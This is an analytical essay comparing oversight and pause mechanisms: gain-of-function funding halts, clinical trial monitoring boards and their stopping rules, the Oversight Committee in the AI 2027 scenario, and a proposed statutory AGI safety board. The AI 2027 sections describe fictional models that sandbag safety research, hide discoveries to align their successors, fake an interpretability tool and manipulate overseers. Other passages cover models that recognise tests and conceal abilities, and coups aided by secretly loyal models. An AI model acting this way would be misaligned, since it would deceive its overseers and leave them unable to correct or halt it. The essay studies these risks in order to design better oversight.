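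The policy also requires an emergency halt if a project may have moved into banned research. The lead researcher must stop work immediately and notify the funding agency within 24 hours. Failure to report can lead to the loss of federal life-science funding for up to five years. The halt is quick because it relies on the person closest to the work, but that person also has the most to lose by reporting.

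The second pause continued after the new policy was issued and, like the first, lasts until officials finish setting up their own procedure. On 28 July, NIH explained in *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) that flagged projects would stay paused until agencies had issued guidance and set up the review body. The deadline for the body was 18 October 2026. NIH put the deadline for guidance at 120 days, or 17 November, but another clause of the policy allows agencies 180 days, which runs into January 2027.

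Scientists disagree about what the procedure will allow. The epidemiologist Marc Lipsitch, who favours stricter controls, thought it could turn out anywhere from too permissive to too restrictive, according to the Society of Environmental Journalists' *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews*. In CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, Allen Segal of ASM said the government should invest in safer facilities and training instead of risking a ban on useful work. The policy covers only research with federal funding or at institutions that receive it, and its drafters acknowledge that stopping all such research would require a new law. S. 854, a bill in the U.S. Congress, would create a Life Sciences Research Security Board.

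### How a monitoring board works

A data and safety monitoring board usually oversees a single clinical trial. It typically has three to seven members, including doctors who know the disease, at least one statistician and often an ethicist. The trial's sponsor, such as a drug company, appoints and pays them, but they take no part in running the trial and should have no financial stake in the result. Since 1998, NIH has required a board for multi-site trials it funds if the treatment could put participants at risk.

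In many large trials, neither the patients nor their doctors know who is receiving the drug. The investigators do not see the results for each group either, because knowing them would change their behaviour. If early figures favoured the drug, doctors might hesitate to enrol patients who could end up in the other group, or might look harder for signs of recovery. Early figures are often wrong, so these reactions could spoil a sound trial. Someone still has to check whether the drug is killing people, so a statistician independent of the investigators compiles the results by group and presents them to the monitoring board in a closed session. The board then tells the sponsor whether to continue, change or stop the trial, and normally keeps the figures confidential.

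These recommendations are advisory too, but sponsors nearly always follow them. A company that continued the trial would have to explain to regulators, ethics committees and possibly a court why it kept giving patients a drug that its own monitoring board had judged harmful.

### A stopping rule with numbers

Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo in two equal groups and will end after 400 deaths. If the drug makes no difference, each death is equally likely in either group, and the gap in deaths between the groups is typically about the square root of the total number of deaths. Dividing the actual gap by that square root gives a score, *z*. For a single test at the end, statisticians usually require a *z* of at least 1.96 in either direction, which chance alone would produce 5 percent of the time.

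Now suppose the board looks at the data five times, once after every 80 deaths, and stops the trial whenever *z* reaches 1.96. Each look can produce a false alarm, so the overall probability of one rises to about 14 percent. In 1979 the statisticians Peter O'Brien and Thomas Fleming published a method that keeps the overall probability at 5 percent by requiring a very high *z* at first and a lower one later. With five looks, the required *z* at look *k* is 2.04 × √(5/*k*).

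| Look | Deaths so far | Required *z* | Probability by chance at that look | Smallest split that stops the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80 | 4.56 | about 1 in 200,000 | 61 to 19 |
| 2 | 160 | 3.23 | about 1 in 800 | 101 to 59 |
| 3 | 240 | 2.63 | about 1 in 120 | 141 to 99 |
| 4 | 320 | 2.28 | about 1 in 44 | 181 to 139 |
| 5 | 400 | 2.04 | about 1 in 24 | 221 to 179 |

The required gap is 42 deaths at every look. After 80 deaths, chance typically produces a gap of about 9, so 42 would be extraordinary. After 400 deaths, it typically produces a gap of 20, so 42 would be only fairly unusual. The early threshold is so strict because results from a small sample vary widely and because the board has four more chances to stop the trial. A trial that ends at the first look also yields little information on side effects that develop slowly, and it probably exaggerates the drug's benefit.

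Boards often use a less demanding threshold for harm than for benefit. A company that wants doctors to adopt a drug needs strong proof that it works, but patients should not have to keep taking a drug until the proof of harm is equally strong. The thresholds are guidelines, so a board can stop a trial that has not crossed one, or continue a trial that has, if the rest of the evidence justifies it.

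### The torcetrapib trial

Pfizer developed torcetrapib to prevent heart attacks by raising HDL, the "good" cholesterol. In its largest trial, about 15,000 high-risk patients took atorvastatin, a standard cholesterol drug, and half of them also took torcetrapib. On 30 November 2006 Pfizer's chief executive, Jeffrey Kindler, told investors that torcetrapib would be among the most important compounds of its generation. Two days later the trial's monitoring board recommended stopping it, after counting 82 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 51 among those taking atorvastatin alone. Pfizer stopped the trial that day and abandoned the drug, on which it had spent about $800 million.

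The gap of 31 deaths, divided by the square root of 133, gives a *z* of about 2.7. A *z* that high would occur by chance in fewer than one in a hundred trials, but it would not have crossed the O'Brien-Fleming boundary above at either of the first two looks. A board that applied that boundary as strictly to harm as to benefit might have let the trial continue.

Barter and colleagues reported the final counts in The New England Journal of Medicine in 2007, after investigators had traced the remaining patients. There were 93 deaths among patients taking torcetrapib and 59 in the comparison group. The drug had also raised HDL by 72 percent and lowered LDL, the "bad" cholesterol, by 25 percent. The board recognized the harm because it was counting deaths; the cholesterol readings alone would have made the drug look like a great success.

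### Restarting, independence and speed

Funding pauses and trial monitoring boards can both stop work within a day, but they differ much more in how the work resumes. A trial that a board ends for harm almost never restarts, though some trials are only paused. AstraZeneca paused its Covid-19 vaccine trials on 6 September 2020 after a British participant fell ill. The British trial resumed within a week, after regulators and an independent committee had reviewed the case, but the US Food and Drug Administration did not allow the American trial to resume until 23 October. In both countries, reviewers were deciding whether the vaccine was safe enough for the trial to continue. In the gain-of-function pauses, however, a finding that a particular project was safe would not normally have allowed it to resume.

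Monitoring boards are less independent than they appear, since the sponsor chooses and pays the members, but they receive complete results from someone outside the investigators' team. The NSABB's members were also outsiders, and their meetings were public, but neither they nor the HHS panel received comparable evidence. The panel relied on agencies to refer cases, and the agencies relied partly on researchers to describe their own work. How a committee overseeing an AI project gets its evidence may matter more than who appoints its members.

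A monitoring board can act quickly because its members know, before the first patient enrols, when they will meet, which figures they will see and roughly what would make them stop the trial. In 2014, by contrast, the government halted gain-of-function research before asking how to judge it, so the research stayed on hold while experts designed the assessment, carried it out and argued about the result.

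### What depends on a countable outcome

A stopping boundary needs an outcome that people can count, that accumulates gradually, and that they can compare with the outcome in a similar untreated group. Frontier AI projects may lack all three. A project usually has one leading system and no control group, and smaller harms may not come first to give warning of the harms that worry people most. Torcetrapib's board could act only because patients had already died, so its method does not work for a harm too large to accept even once.

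An AI committee could count other things, such as failed safety tests or attempts by a model to evade monitoring. These resemble the cholesterol readings more than the deaths, because they may not track the real danger and could improve while it grows. A misaligned model that recognised a test could behave well until the test ended. Repeated looks are a problem here too, because if a committee runs hundreds of tests on every new model, some will give alarming results by chance. Any threshold for pausing AI has to allow for that.

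AI projects could adopt other features of monitoring boards that don't depend on counting deaths. A project could fix review dates, write down in advance which findings would stop the work, and send its evidence directly to the committee rather than through managers who want to proceed. It could also agree on the conditions for restarting before anyone has a stake in a particular pause.

Gain-of-function research is closer to AI in this respect, because the feared event is a rare catastrophe and experts must estimate its probability without a series of past cases. Whether Covid-19 was such a case is still in dispute. The lack of past cases may help explain why the government twice tied the end of its pause to a new review process, since officials could finish writing a procedure but no trial could have shown them that the risk was acceptable.

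## The Oversight Committee in the AI 2027 scenario

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) is a scenario in which an American oversight committee has to judge a catastrophic risk within weeks, with no past cases to guide it. It follows a fictional company, OpenBrain, from 2025 until AI systems far exceed human ability. Kokotajlo and colleagues wrote it by repeatedly asking what would happen next, drawing on interviews, trends and tabletop exercises, and they admit that much of it is guesswork. The scenario is therefore not evidence of how a real committee would behave, but it describes in unusual detail what such a committee might know and who might be pressing it to decide.

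### How the committee comes to vote

By September 2027 in the scenario, OpenBrain's newest model, Agent-4, does AI research better than any human. Hundreds of thousands of copies work inside the company, which now makes about as much algorithmic progress in a week as it ordinarily would in a year. An older model, Agent-3, monitors the copies, but Agent-4 is much more capable and also handles the company's cybersecurity.

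Agent-4 is misaligned and plans to design a successor that will serve Agent-4's goals. OpenBrain's staff have only indirect signs of this. Adding random noise to copies of Agent-4 improves their results on some safety research, which suggests that the model has been underperforming on purpose. Probes of its internal activity keep picking up thoughts about deception and takeover, sometimes during unrelated work, but they also give false alarms. Experiments with deliberately misaligned models have shown that the company's usual methods would not reliably detect or remove misalignment.

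OpenBrain's safety team wants to stop using Agent-4 and go back to Agent-3 while it investigates. The executives hesitate because the evidence is circumstantial and a Chinese rival, DeepCent, is only two months behind. In October a whistleblower leaks the team's memo to The New York Times. Congress issues subpoenas, and foreign governments demand a pause. The White House worries about misalignment, job losses, and the power of a private company. It amends its contract with OpenBrain to create the Oversight Committee, which includes several officials and the company's leaders.

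The committee's authority comes from a contract, so it covers only OpenBrain. "AI 2027" calls it a joint management committee, so its decisions presumably bind the company. The scenario does not explain how the committee would break a tie. Because Agent-4 is already running, it would probably keep running if the committee deadlocked.

The worried researchers tell the committee that years of progress are happening in weeks and that the whole project now depends on Agent-4. They argue that if the company keeps trusting a misaligned model, there is a serious chance of an AI takeover. Other researchers and executives reply that the evidence is inconclusive and that Agent-4 can do little harm while Agent-3 monitors it. They add that a slowdown would give up America's lead unless the government sabotaged the Chinese project, probably with military strikes, or negotiated a last-minute treaty, both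 of which they consider far-fetched. The chief executive, who only pretends to be neutral, suggests giving Agent-4 more safety training and better monitoring while the work continues at almost full speed.

Everyone who briefs the committee works for the company, as do some of the committee's members. Unlike a clinical trial's monitoring board, the committee has no independent source of evidence.

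### Two endings from a 6–4 vote

The scenario then splits into two endings. In one, the committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4, and in the other it votes 6–4 to slow down. Only two members need to switch sides to change the result, and neither majority would meet a two-thirds requirement.

If the committee votes to continue, OpenBrain retrains Agent-4 a little and edits its "Spec", the document that sets out the goals and rules a model should follow. This removes the warning signs without fixing the fault. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to protect Agent-4's interests, and Agent-5 soon controls what the committee sees. For example, it builds a tool for reading models' thoughts that is accurate in every test but falsely reports that the model's real thoughts are harmless. The committee responds by giving Agent-5 more autonomy. The members could vote again at any time, but they would rely on evidence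 that Agent-5 had arranged. In 2030 a later AI system kills almost everyone.

If the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain does not shut Agent-4 down immediately, because the members who want to go faster remain influential. It first locks the memory bank through which half a million copies of Agent-4 share information. The copies then have to write to each other in English on Slack, where weaker models can read every message. The company also brings in several dozen outside researchers, who isolate saved versions of Agent-4 from different weeks and question each one about its earlier work. The versions cannot coordinate, so they contradict each other. The researchers work out that Agent-4 was hiding its discoveries so that it could align the next model to itself. On this evidence, the company shuts Agent-4 down and restarts Agent-3.

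The order of these steps would suit a real committee, because locking the memory required only suspicion, was less disruptive than a shutdown, and helped the researchers get the stronger evidence needed to justify a shutdown.

Shutting down Agent-4 may be harder in practice. Agent-4 runs OpenBrain's cybersecurity, so it might notice the plan and resist unless the committee acted without its knowledge. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), a variation on the scenario, drops the assumption that OpenBrain can simply shut Agent-4 down. It also gives OpenBrain two strong competitors only one month behind.

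Nobody in the original story sets a condition for ending the slowdown. OpenBrain trains Safer-1 to replace Agent-4. Safer-1 reasons in English that people can read, but it speeds up AI research only 20-fold, compared with 70-fold for Agent-4. As DeepCent catches up, the president uses the Defense Production Act to close the AGI projects of five other American companies and sell most of their computing power to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI compute from 20 to 50 percent. The companies' leaders have agreed to this in return for concessions, including a place in the project, so they do not challenge it in court.

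The extra compute gradually puts OpenBrain ahead again. By April 2028 it has a superintelligent model, and some of the staff want more time to check whether it is aligned. The company continues anyway because DeepCent is close behind, the same argument that lost the vote in October 2027.

People keep control of AI in this ending, but Kokotajlo and colleagues do not recommend it as a plan. They think that although the vote to slow down was the better choice, the events after it depend on luck and optimistic assumptions about alignment. In July 2026, the same group called for a "verified slowdown" agreed between the United States and China, as Axios' *First look* (2026) reported.

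### Does a pause hand the lead to a rival?

The argument that OpenBrain should not pause because a rival would take the lead holds only if DeepCent is close enough to overtake the company and would not agree to pause too. A Chinese victory would also have to be bad enough to justify the risk of continuing with Agent-4.

OpenBrain's two-month lead gives the committee enough time to investigate Agent-4, but little time to replace it. In the slowdown ending, OpenBrain loses its lead mainly because it spends October training a less capable model. Questioning the copies of Agent-4 takes only weeks. The committee could have approved the investigation first and waited for the result before deciding whether to replace the model. If the rival had been only one month behind, the committee would have had much less time to do this.

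China is also more willing to stop than the executives assume. In the race ending, it offers large concessions in exchange for a treaty to pause, partly because Chinese experts have warned the leadership about misalignment. The president turns down the offer because the United States is winning. In the slowdown ending, China again wants both countries to slow down, but neither government wants to be seen giving in, and neither trusts the technology for detecting violations. The committee could not have counted on a deal in October, but it could have asked the government to find out whether one was possible.

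A lead in AI is worth much less to a country that cannot control its AI. In the scenario's race ending, OpenBrain stays ahead of DeepCent throughout, but its lead benefits Agent-5 rather than the United States.

### The choice as expected loss

The two dangers can be compared by expected loss, which is the size of a loss multiplied by its probability. Let *L* be the loss if people lose control of AI. The probability of that is *p* without a pause and *p*′ with one. Let *R* be the loss if the rival wins, and *q* the amount by which a pause raises the probability of a rival's victory. A pause avoids an expected loss of (*p* − *p*′)*L* and adds one of *qR*, so it is the better choice when

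(*p* − *p*′)*L* > *qR*.

Suppose, for illustration, that *p* is 0.20, *p*′ is 0.05 and *q* is 0.30. The pause then avoids 0.15*L* and adds 0.30*R*, so it is better if *R* is less than half of *L*. Two members who accept these probabilities could still disagree, because one who thinks a rival's victory would be a third as bad as losing control should vote to pause, while one who thinks it would be two thirds as bad should vote to continue.

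| Illustrative case | *p* | *p*′ | *q* | Pausing is better if |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Example above | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.30 | *R* is under 0.5*L* |
| The model is probably safe anyway | 0.05 | 0.02 | 0.30 | *R* is under 0.1*L* |
| The pause fixes little | 0.20 | 0.15 | 0.30 | *R* is under 0.17*L* |
| The pause is short or the rival far behind | 0.20 | 0.05 | 0.05 | *R* is under 3*L* |

OpenBrain's committee could not know *p*, because the warning signs might have been false alarms, or *p*′, because that depended on whether researchers could find and repair the fault. It had a better idea of *q*, since it had an estimate of DeepCent's lag and could limit the length of the pause. But *q* also depended on how fast DeepCent would move and whether China would agree to stop.

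*R* depends partly on a value judgment and partly on a forecast about world politics. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI* (2026) notes that there has been comparatively little rigorous study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China. *R* also has to include the chance that the rival loses control of its own AI. In the scenario, DeepCent's model does turn out to be misaligned. If the rival's chance of losing control is 20 percent, the same as OpenBrain's, that possibility alone adds 0.2*L* to *R*. For *R* to stay below half of *L*, a victory by a rival that keeps control would have to be less than 0.375 times as bad as losing control.

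A government can also try to reduce *R*. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should become more resilient and prepare to counter an adversary's AI-enabled forces, whatever the pace of the race. If their strategy worked, falling behind would do less damage and a pause would be easier to justify, although they do not propose a slowdown.

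Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner’s Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, reach a similar condition for two countries that each choose between a normal and an accelerated pace. The country that gets AGI first receives *A*, and the other receives *B*. If only one accelerates, the slower country still has a probability *x* of coming first, which is less than one half. If either accelerates, both pay a cost *c* for the extra danger. When the other country keeps to the normal pace, accelerating pays if

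(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) > *c*.

This is the committee's inequality reversed, with 0.5 − *x* in place of *q*, *A* − *B* in place of *R*, and *c* in place of (*p* − *p*′)*L*. When it holds, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. Each does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both would be better off if neither did. When *c* is larger, mutual restraint is stable because neither country gains by breaking it. Mutual racing is also stable, so the countries still have to coordinate.

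Their model offers less support for pausing alone. If the rival accelerates, both countries incur *c* regardless, so a country that holds back gains no safety and is more likely to come second. The committee's inequality assumes that a pause at OpenBrain lowers the overall chance of losing control of AI. That is doubtful if DeepCent is about to build an equally dangerous model, which is probably the best reason to prefer a joint pause. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) gets a bleaker result from a one-round game between the United States and China, in which cooperation gives the highest economic growth but the dominant equilibrium is mutual sabotage.

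### The committee as a holder of power

Even a committee that makes the right choice about Agent-4 may become dangerous itself. The White House created OpenBrain's committee to supervise the company, but after the American companies merge, the committee decides whom the most capable American AI systems obey. It has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president. The full committee must approve any change to the Spec, and the models must put its orders above those of any individual leader.

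The members do not trust each other, so they agree that all of them, along with their staff and AI assistants, may read the logs of all conversations with the models except those of ordinary consumers. This makes it hard for one member to get a model's help in plotting against the rest, but it does not protect people outside the committee if the members act together. In May 2028, the public gets a smaller model with undisclosed instructions to improve public sentiment about AI.

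The committee also decides how much the models may help candidates in the 2028 election. Its members include the president and several allies but few supporters of the opposition candidate. They still give both major parties equal access, partly on principle and partly to avoid a leak to the press. Kokotajlo and colleagues doubt that this arrangement could last. They expect the committee would eventually have to surrender its power or use AI to undermine democracy, and they find both outcomes plausible.

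Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue in *AI-enabled coups* that advanced AI could remove an old obstacle to seizing power. Taking over a country has always required help from many people, such as soldiers and officials, who can refuse. If AI systems can do their work, whoever controls the systems no longer needs their consent. The head of a state or company could replace staff with AI systems that obey only that leader. Someone with access to training could give a model a secret loyalty, which the model could then pass on to its successors. A small group could also keep the most powerful systems to itself and use them to outmanoeuvre everyone else.

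A committee like OpenBrain's gives some protection against these dangers. One chief executive is more likely to attempt a coup than ten or twenty people are to agree on one, and it is harder to introduce a secret loyalty if the whole committee must approve changes to the Spec. But the merger that protected OpenBrain's lead also closed the rival American projects, whose models might have helped others detect or resist a coup.

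Kokotajlo and colleagues reply that a power grab is far from inevitable. Developers could train models to follow the law, refuse to secretly change their successors' goals, and stay out of a constitutional crisis. Many people could use AI to help them monitor any use of the most powerful capabilities. But these safeguards depend on the people who control the training, and those are the same people the safeguards have to restrain.

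A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* thought a human coup would mainly reduce the chance that nobody takes over, rather than the chance of an AI takeover. Someone who attempts a coup with AI has to trust the models to seize power and cannot easily use other people to check them, so misaligned models could more easily take power for themselves. The commenter accepted that a successful coup would be some evidence that alignment had worked, since the models would have handed power to the person who asked for it.

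In AI 2027, the opposition candidate wants Congress to control the AI systems, and the vice president answers that Congress would be too slow. Both have a point, but a committee can make urgent decisions and still let Congress see its records. The possibility of a leak seems to restrain OpenBrain's committee more than its formal rules do. Congressional access to the logs and legal protection for whistleblowers would therefore probably do more good than another internal rule.

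### How players in government roles decide

Tabletop exercises give some evidence of how officials might act in an AI crisis. RAND, a policy research institute, had run 52 sessions on nine scenarios by October 2025, according to Girven. In many of the sessions, participants play members of a group that advises the president and discuss a crisis for two hours.

*Infinite Potential* (Predd, Chessen and Smith, 2025) describes six sessions on a race with China. Players first learned that China planned to spend $200 billion to reach AGI within twelve months. Then an American company reported reaching what it called AGI and asked for government support. Players who worried more about falling behind China than about threats to humanity wanted to speed up American work or hold back China's. Those who stressed safety were willing to give up some advantage for an understanding with China. Players who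 thought the first country to reach AGI would gain a lasting advantage favoured more aggressive action that would bypass the government's normal procedures.

Because they were all responding to the same scenario, much of their disagreement seems to have been about the relative size of *R* and *L*. If a real committee divided the same way, whoever chose its members might determine the outcome of a 6–4 vote before the members heard any evidence.

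Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues (2025), in a second *Infinite Potential* report, ran a scenario closer to a loss of control. A cyberattack had killed 26 people in Los Angeles, and the players did not know who was responsible. They would treat an attack by China as an act of war, but if a rogue AI system was responsible, they would need China's help to contain it. These responses were incompatible, so the players looked for "no-regret" steps that would make sense in either case, such as isolating data centres that might be compromised. Locking Agent-4's shared memory in AI 2027 is a similar step.

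A week later in the scenario, investigators confirmed that uncontrolled AI agents were responsible and spreading worldwide. Players in every session wanted to shut down vulnerable systems but doubted the government could. They did not know which systems were most at risk, and they thought the United States had no adequate plan for finding compromised systems and switching them off. A committee that votes for a halt would face the same problem unless someone had already prepared a way to carry it out.

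Only 17 of the 50 players in these four sessions were current or former government officials, and most of the others were analysts. The players also knew their decisions had no real consequences. The exercises are probably more useful for finding missing plans and information than for predicting how a president's advisers would vote.

RAND's *Insights from table-top exercises in Europe on AI safety and cyber misuse* describes three sessions in which criminals used a fictional model, FlowGPT, for cyberattacks. The players spent much of their time on the question of when the attacks would count as a national crisis. They also faced a conflict of interest, because the state had publicly backed and funded the model's developer, and acting against the company meant admitting that the government had failed. A joint committee would share this conflict, and its officials may be reluctant to stop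 a project after approving its earlier steps. In the race ending of AI 2027, Agent-5 finds the committee easy to persuade, partly because the members have already decided that things are probably fine.

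## A proposed safety board with legal power over a US government project

The committee in AI 2027 depended on one company for its evidence and on a contract with that company for its authority. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes a board of technical experts that would get its authority from Congress and inspect the project directly. She imagines that the US government has brought AGI development under its direct control in a single project. No such project exists, and she takes no position on whether it would be a good idea. The design draws on her interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance.

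The board would decide whether the project may train a large model at a new level of compute, and whether it may use a trained model internally for particular kinds of research. Because Congress would grant these powers by law, the project's managers could not overrule the board. The board could also demand reports from the technical teams and would have the same access to data centres, information and staff as on-site contractors.

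Hastings-Woodhouse wants civilians to lead the board because AGI would have many uses outside the military. The technical experts would be voting members of the board, unlike the physicists who advised the Interim Committee from a separate panel in 1945.

The board's authority would cover only technical safety. It could order a halt, but the wider government would decide how the United States should use its AI and whether to negotiate with China after a halt. A separate division would track foreign AI projects and plan for crises. She hopes this limit on the board will reduce the danger of giving a few experts too much power.

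She concedes that technical safety and strategy overlap, since fear of a rival can change how much risk people will accept. The board would also set the acceptable level of risk, which is partly a value judgment. In terms of the inequality used for AI 2027's vote, the board would estimate how much a pause would reduce the danger, and other officials would estimate its downsides. Separating the two jobs should protect the estimate of danger from political pressure, but the design leaves unclear who would make the final decision by weighing the two estimates.

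### Two nuclear safety bodies as models

The closest model for the board's membership is the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board, an independent agency that oversees the Energy Department's nuclear weapons facilities. The president appoints up to five members, with the Senate's approval, and no more than three may belong to the same party. By law, they must be respected experts in nuclear safety, and the National Academy of Sciences keeps a list of qualified people. The Energy Department must let the agency into its facilities and respond to its recommendations, but it can reject them.

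The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses civilian nuclear power plants, issues binding rulings. The president appoints its five commissioners in much the same way, though the law does not require any particular expertise. They make policy and settle appeals, and leave most of the work on individual plants to licensing boards and a staff of nearly 3,000. An AGI board could make the main decisions itself, because most of the danger would come from one project's largest model.

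Hastings-Woodhouse proposes a board with the membership rules of the weapons board and the legal power of the NRC. Congress has not given either body both. It gave the NRC power over civilian plants, but it let the department refuse the advice of the safety board for the government's own weapons work. An AGI project would be closer to the weapons work, so she is asking for more power than Congress was willing to give the weapons board.

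A law also does not guarantee that members can vote freely. In June 2025 President Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, an NRC commissioner, without giving a cause. A president who wanted the AGI project to move faster might also dismiss members who voted no, unless Congress protected them and the courts upheld the protection.

### Who counts as an expert

Congress could ask for experts in nuclear safety because that profession already existed. No comparable profession exists for catastrophic AI risk, and accomplished machine-learning researchers may know little about it. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey of 111 AI experts, most of whom had not heard of basic concepts in the field. Familiarity with those concepts strongly predicted how respondents saw the risk. She also cites informal polling at NeurIPS, the main annual machine-learning conference, where many researchers did not know the term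 "artificial general intelligence". The term is surely better known by late 2026, but knowing it does not qualify someone to judge a safety case.

She would therefore select members who understand how AI could escape control or enable mass harm. A long list of machine-learning publications would not be enough. She suggests recruiting from CAISI, the government's testing centre, and from independent research groups such as METR, Redwood Research and FAR AI. People who have tested defence technology might also be suitable. The pool of candidates would be small, because the project may have hired many of the AI companies' employees.

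This selection method could affect how the board votes. People may become more worried as they learn about the risks, or worried people may be more likely to study them. If the second is true, a board of specialists would be more cautious than equally capable people who had chosen other subjects. Choosing members by their publications would probably make the board less cautious, because published machine-learning researchers tend to give lower estimates of the risk than people who work on safety. Limiting the number of members from one party would not help much, since views on the risk do not depend on party. Congress could instead require the list of candidates to include people who disagree about the size of the risk but can all follow the technical evidence.

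### How warnings would reach the board

Technical teams would report to the board at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and whenever a model showed a capability on a list of dangerous ones. They would also report each time the project's "effective compute", which is computing power adjusted for improvements in algorithms, grew by a set factor. The number of reports would depend heavily on that factor. In 2025 OpenAI's safety framework called for tests at every doubling, Anthropic's at every fourfold increase and Google DeepMind's at every sixfold increase. Over a 64-fold increase, those rules would produce six, three and two reports respectively.

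Hastings-Woodhouse wants teams to report a capability well before it reaches the level that would require a pause. For urgent warnings, she would adapt CRITIC, a system that American agencies have used since 1959 to send critical intelligence to the president and other senior officials. In its first year, CRITIC cut the average delay from nine and a half hours to less than one hour.

Two teams inside the project would also examine its risks. An audit team would look for weaknesses in the safety methods, and a risk monitoring team would estimate the probability of a catastrophe at each checkpoint. The risk monitoring team would have no other duties, so its members would not have to defend their own safety work. Its role resembles that of the independent statistician who prepares results for a clinical trial's monitoring board, except that its members would still belong to the project.

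### A pause from start to finish

A junior engineer who saw a model trying to break out of its training environment could have the training run stopped without a manager's permission. The engineer would only need to tell a designated point of contact, who would carry out the instruction. Senior staff would take turns in this role and would stay away from the model while on duty so that it could not talk them out of acting.

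The engineer would then have to justify the halt, perhaps within an hour, in a report to the compliance and risk monitoring teams. Longer pauses would need approval from more senior people. If the teams found the threat credible, the case would go within several more hours to the board and a senior official in the executive branch. If nobody had resolved the problem by then, the board would decide whether to extend the pause or resume training. The technical team would have to present a safety case before training resumed.

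Hastings-Woodhouse takes the idea partly from Toyota, where anyone on a production line can pull a cord to stop it, and from airlines, which train junior crew to challenge their captains. She recognises that a saboteur could misuse the power. The project could instead let staff request a pause and have a safety team quickly review it. But some researchers think an AI system could improve itself to far beyond human ability within hours or even minutes. She calls this speculative but not ruled out, so she considers an immediate right to stop more cautious.

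False alarms need not delay the project much if the first halt is short. Suppose, for example, that a thousand employees each stop the project's main run by mistake once every ten years. That would be about a hundred false alarms a year. If each halt lasted an hour, they would take up just over 1 percent of the year, not counting the time needed to restart.

The president could also order an immediate halt, for example during a diplomatic crisis with a country alarmed by American progress. For security, the project's data centres would have no outside network connection, so the president could not use a remote switch and the order would go through the same point of contact. Because one absent or unwilling person could block both routes, a real project would need at least one deputy.

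At first, the pause ends unless someone more senior extends it, but once the case reaches the board, the run stays stopped unless the board votes to resume. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests requiring a supermajority for that vote. The teams that judge the engineer's report in the first hours could therefore matter as much as the board. If they dismissed the report, the board might never consider it, much as the panel on gain-of-function research never saw the projects that agencies did not refer. The reporting rules would catch some of these cases, and Congress could cover the rest by requiring the project to tell the board about every halt.

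The design also does not specify who ends a halt that the president ordered for diplomatic reasons. The board makes the final decision on resuming, but a diplomatic crisis is outside its remit, and a safety case would not show that the crisis was over.

### The four checkpoints and the safety case

Emergency halts are for unexpected events. For steps the project can plan, Hastings-Woodhouse proposes four checkpoints, each requiring a safety case and a vote. The evidence a team can offer changes as the model develops.

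| Checkpoint | What the board would approve | Evidence a team could have by then |
|---|---|---|
| Before pre-training | The main training run | Tests of smaller or older models |
| After pre-training | Post-training, which refines the model and adds safety features | Tests of the new but unfinished model |
| Before internal deployment | Use inside the project, perhaps only for some purposes | Tests of the finished model |
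| Before each expansion of permissions | Access to more systems, data or compute | The model's record with its existing permissions |

In AI 2027, the committee first met when Agent-4 was already doing most of the company's research. Under these rules, the board would have voted at least three times before the model began that work. The fourth checkpoint may be the hardest to apply, because voting on every small change of permissions would leave the board little time for anything else.

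A safety case must show that the risk is below a limit, so a team cannot pass just because nobody has found a problem. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, for example, requires a reactor's designer to show that a large core meltdown would be expected less than once in 10,000 years. It also requires an emergency plan before a plant can operate, and each AI safety case would include one too. The board would set the risk limits for AI, perhaps with a lower one for an irreversible loss of control than for other harms.

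Reactor designers can estimate the chance of a meltdown from what they know about pumps, valves and steel, but AI researchers cannot yet make a comparable estimate for a frontier model. Hastings-Woodhouse mentions two possible routes, a thorough understanding of the model's internal workings or a mathematical proof of safety, but neither exists for such a model. Behavioural tests are easier to run, but a model may recognise them and hide its abilities. She proposes "limit evals", which would test whether a model can do large-scale damage, such as guiding an amateur through every step of making a biological weapon. They would be expensive and would measure what a model can do better than what it is inclined to do.

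### What the voting rule does

The project could pass a checkpoint only if a supermajority of the board approved. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests simple majorities for decisions that are easy to reverse, such as adopting a new test. She does not specify the size of the board or the supermajority. If the board had ten members and required two thirds to approve, a 6–4 vote to proceed, as in AI 2027, would be a simple majority but one vote short of the supermajority.

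The effect on mistakes depends on how often members are wrong and whether they make the same mistakes. As an illustration, suppose each of ten members errs 40 percent of the time, independently of the others. Each then votes for an unsafe step with probability 0.4 and for a safe step with probability 0.6. If that probability is *p*, the chance that exactly *k* members vote yes is

C(10, *k*) × *p*^*k* × (1 − *p*)^(10 − *k*),

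where C(10, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* members from ten. Adding the results for every *k* from the required number of votes up to ten gives the chance of approval.

| | Six votes required | Seven votes required |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of approving an unsafe step | 17% | 5% |
| Chance of approving a safe step | 63% | 38% |

Requiring the seventh vote prevents most of the wrong approvals but also blocks many safe steps. If 20 of every 100 proposed steps are unsafe, moving from six votes to seven would stop about two more unsafe steps and about 20 more safe ones. The stricter rule is worth having if approving an unsafe step is more than about nine times as bad as delaying a safe one. That is easy to believe for a step that could lead to a permanent loss of control, but it may not be for a minor change of permissions.

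The delays add up across checkpoints. If the votes at different checkpoints were also independent, a model that was safe throughout would pass all four at the first attempt 16 percent of the time with six votes required, and 2 percent with seven. The project could try again after a refusal, but this would also give unsafe models more chances to pass. With seven votes required, an unsafe step with a 5 percent chance of approval each time would have about a 43 percent chance of passing at least once in ten attempts. Clinical trials have the same problem when researchers check the data repeatedly, so the board should probably hear a case again only when the team brings new evidence or has changed the system.

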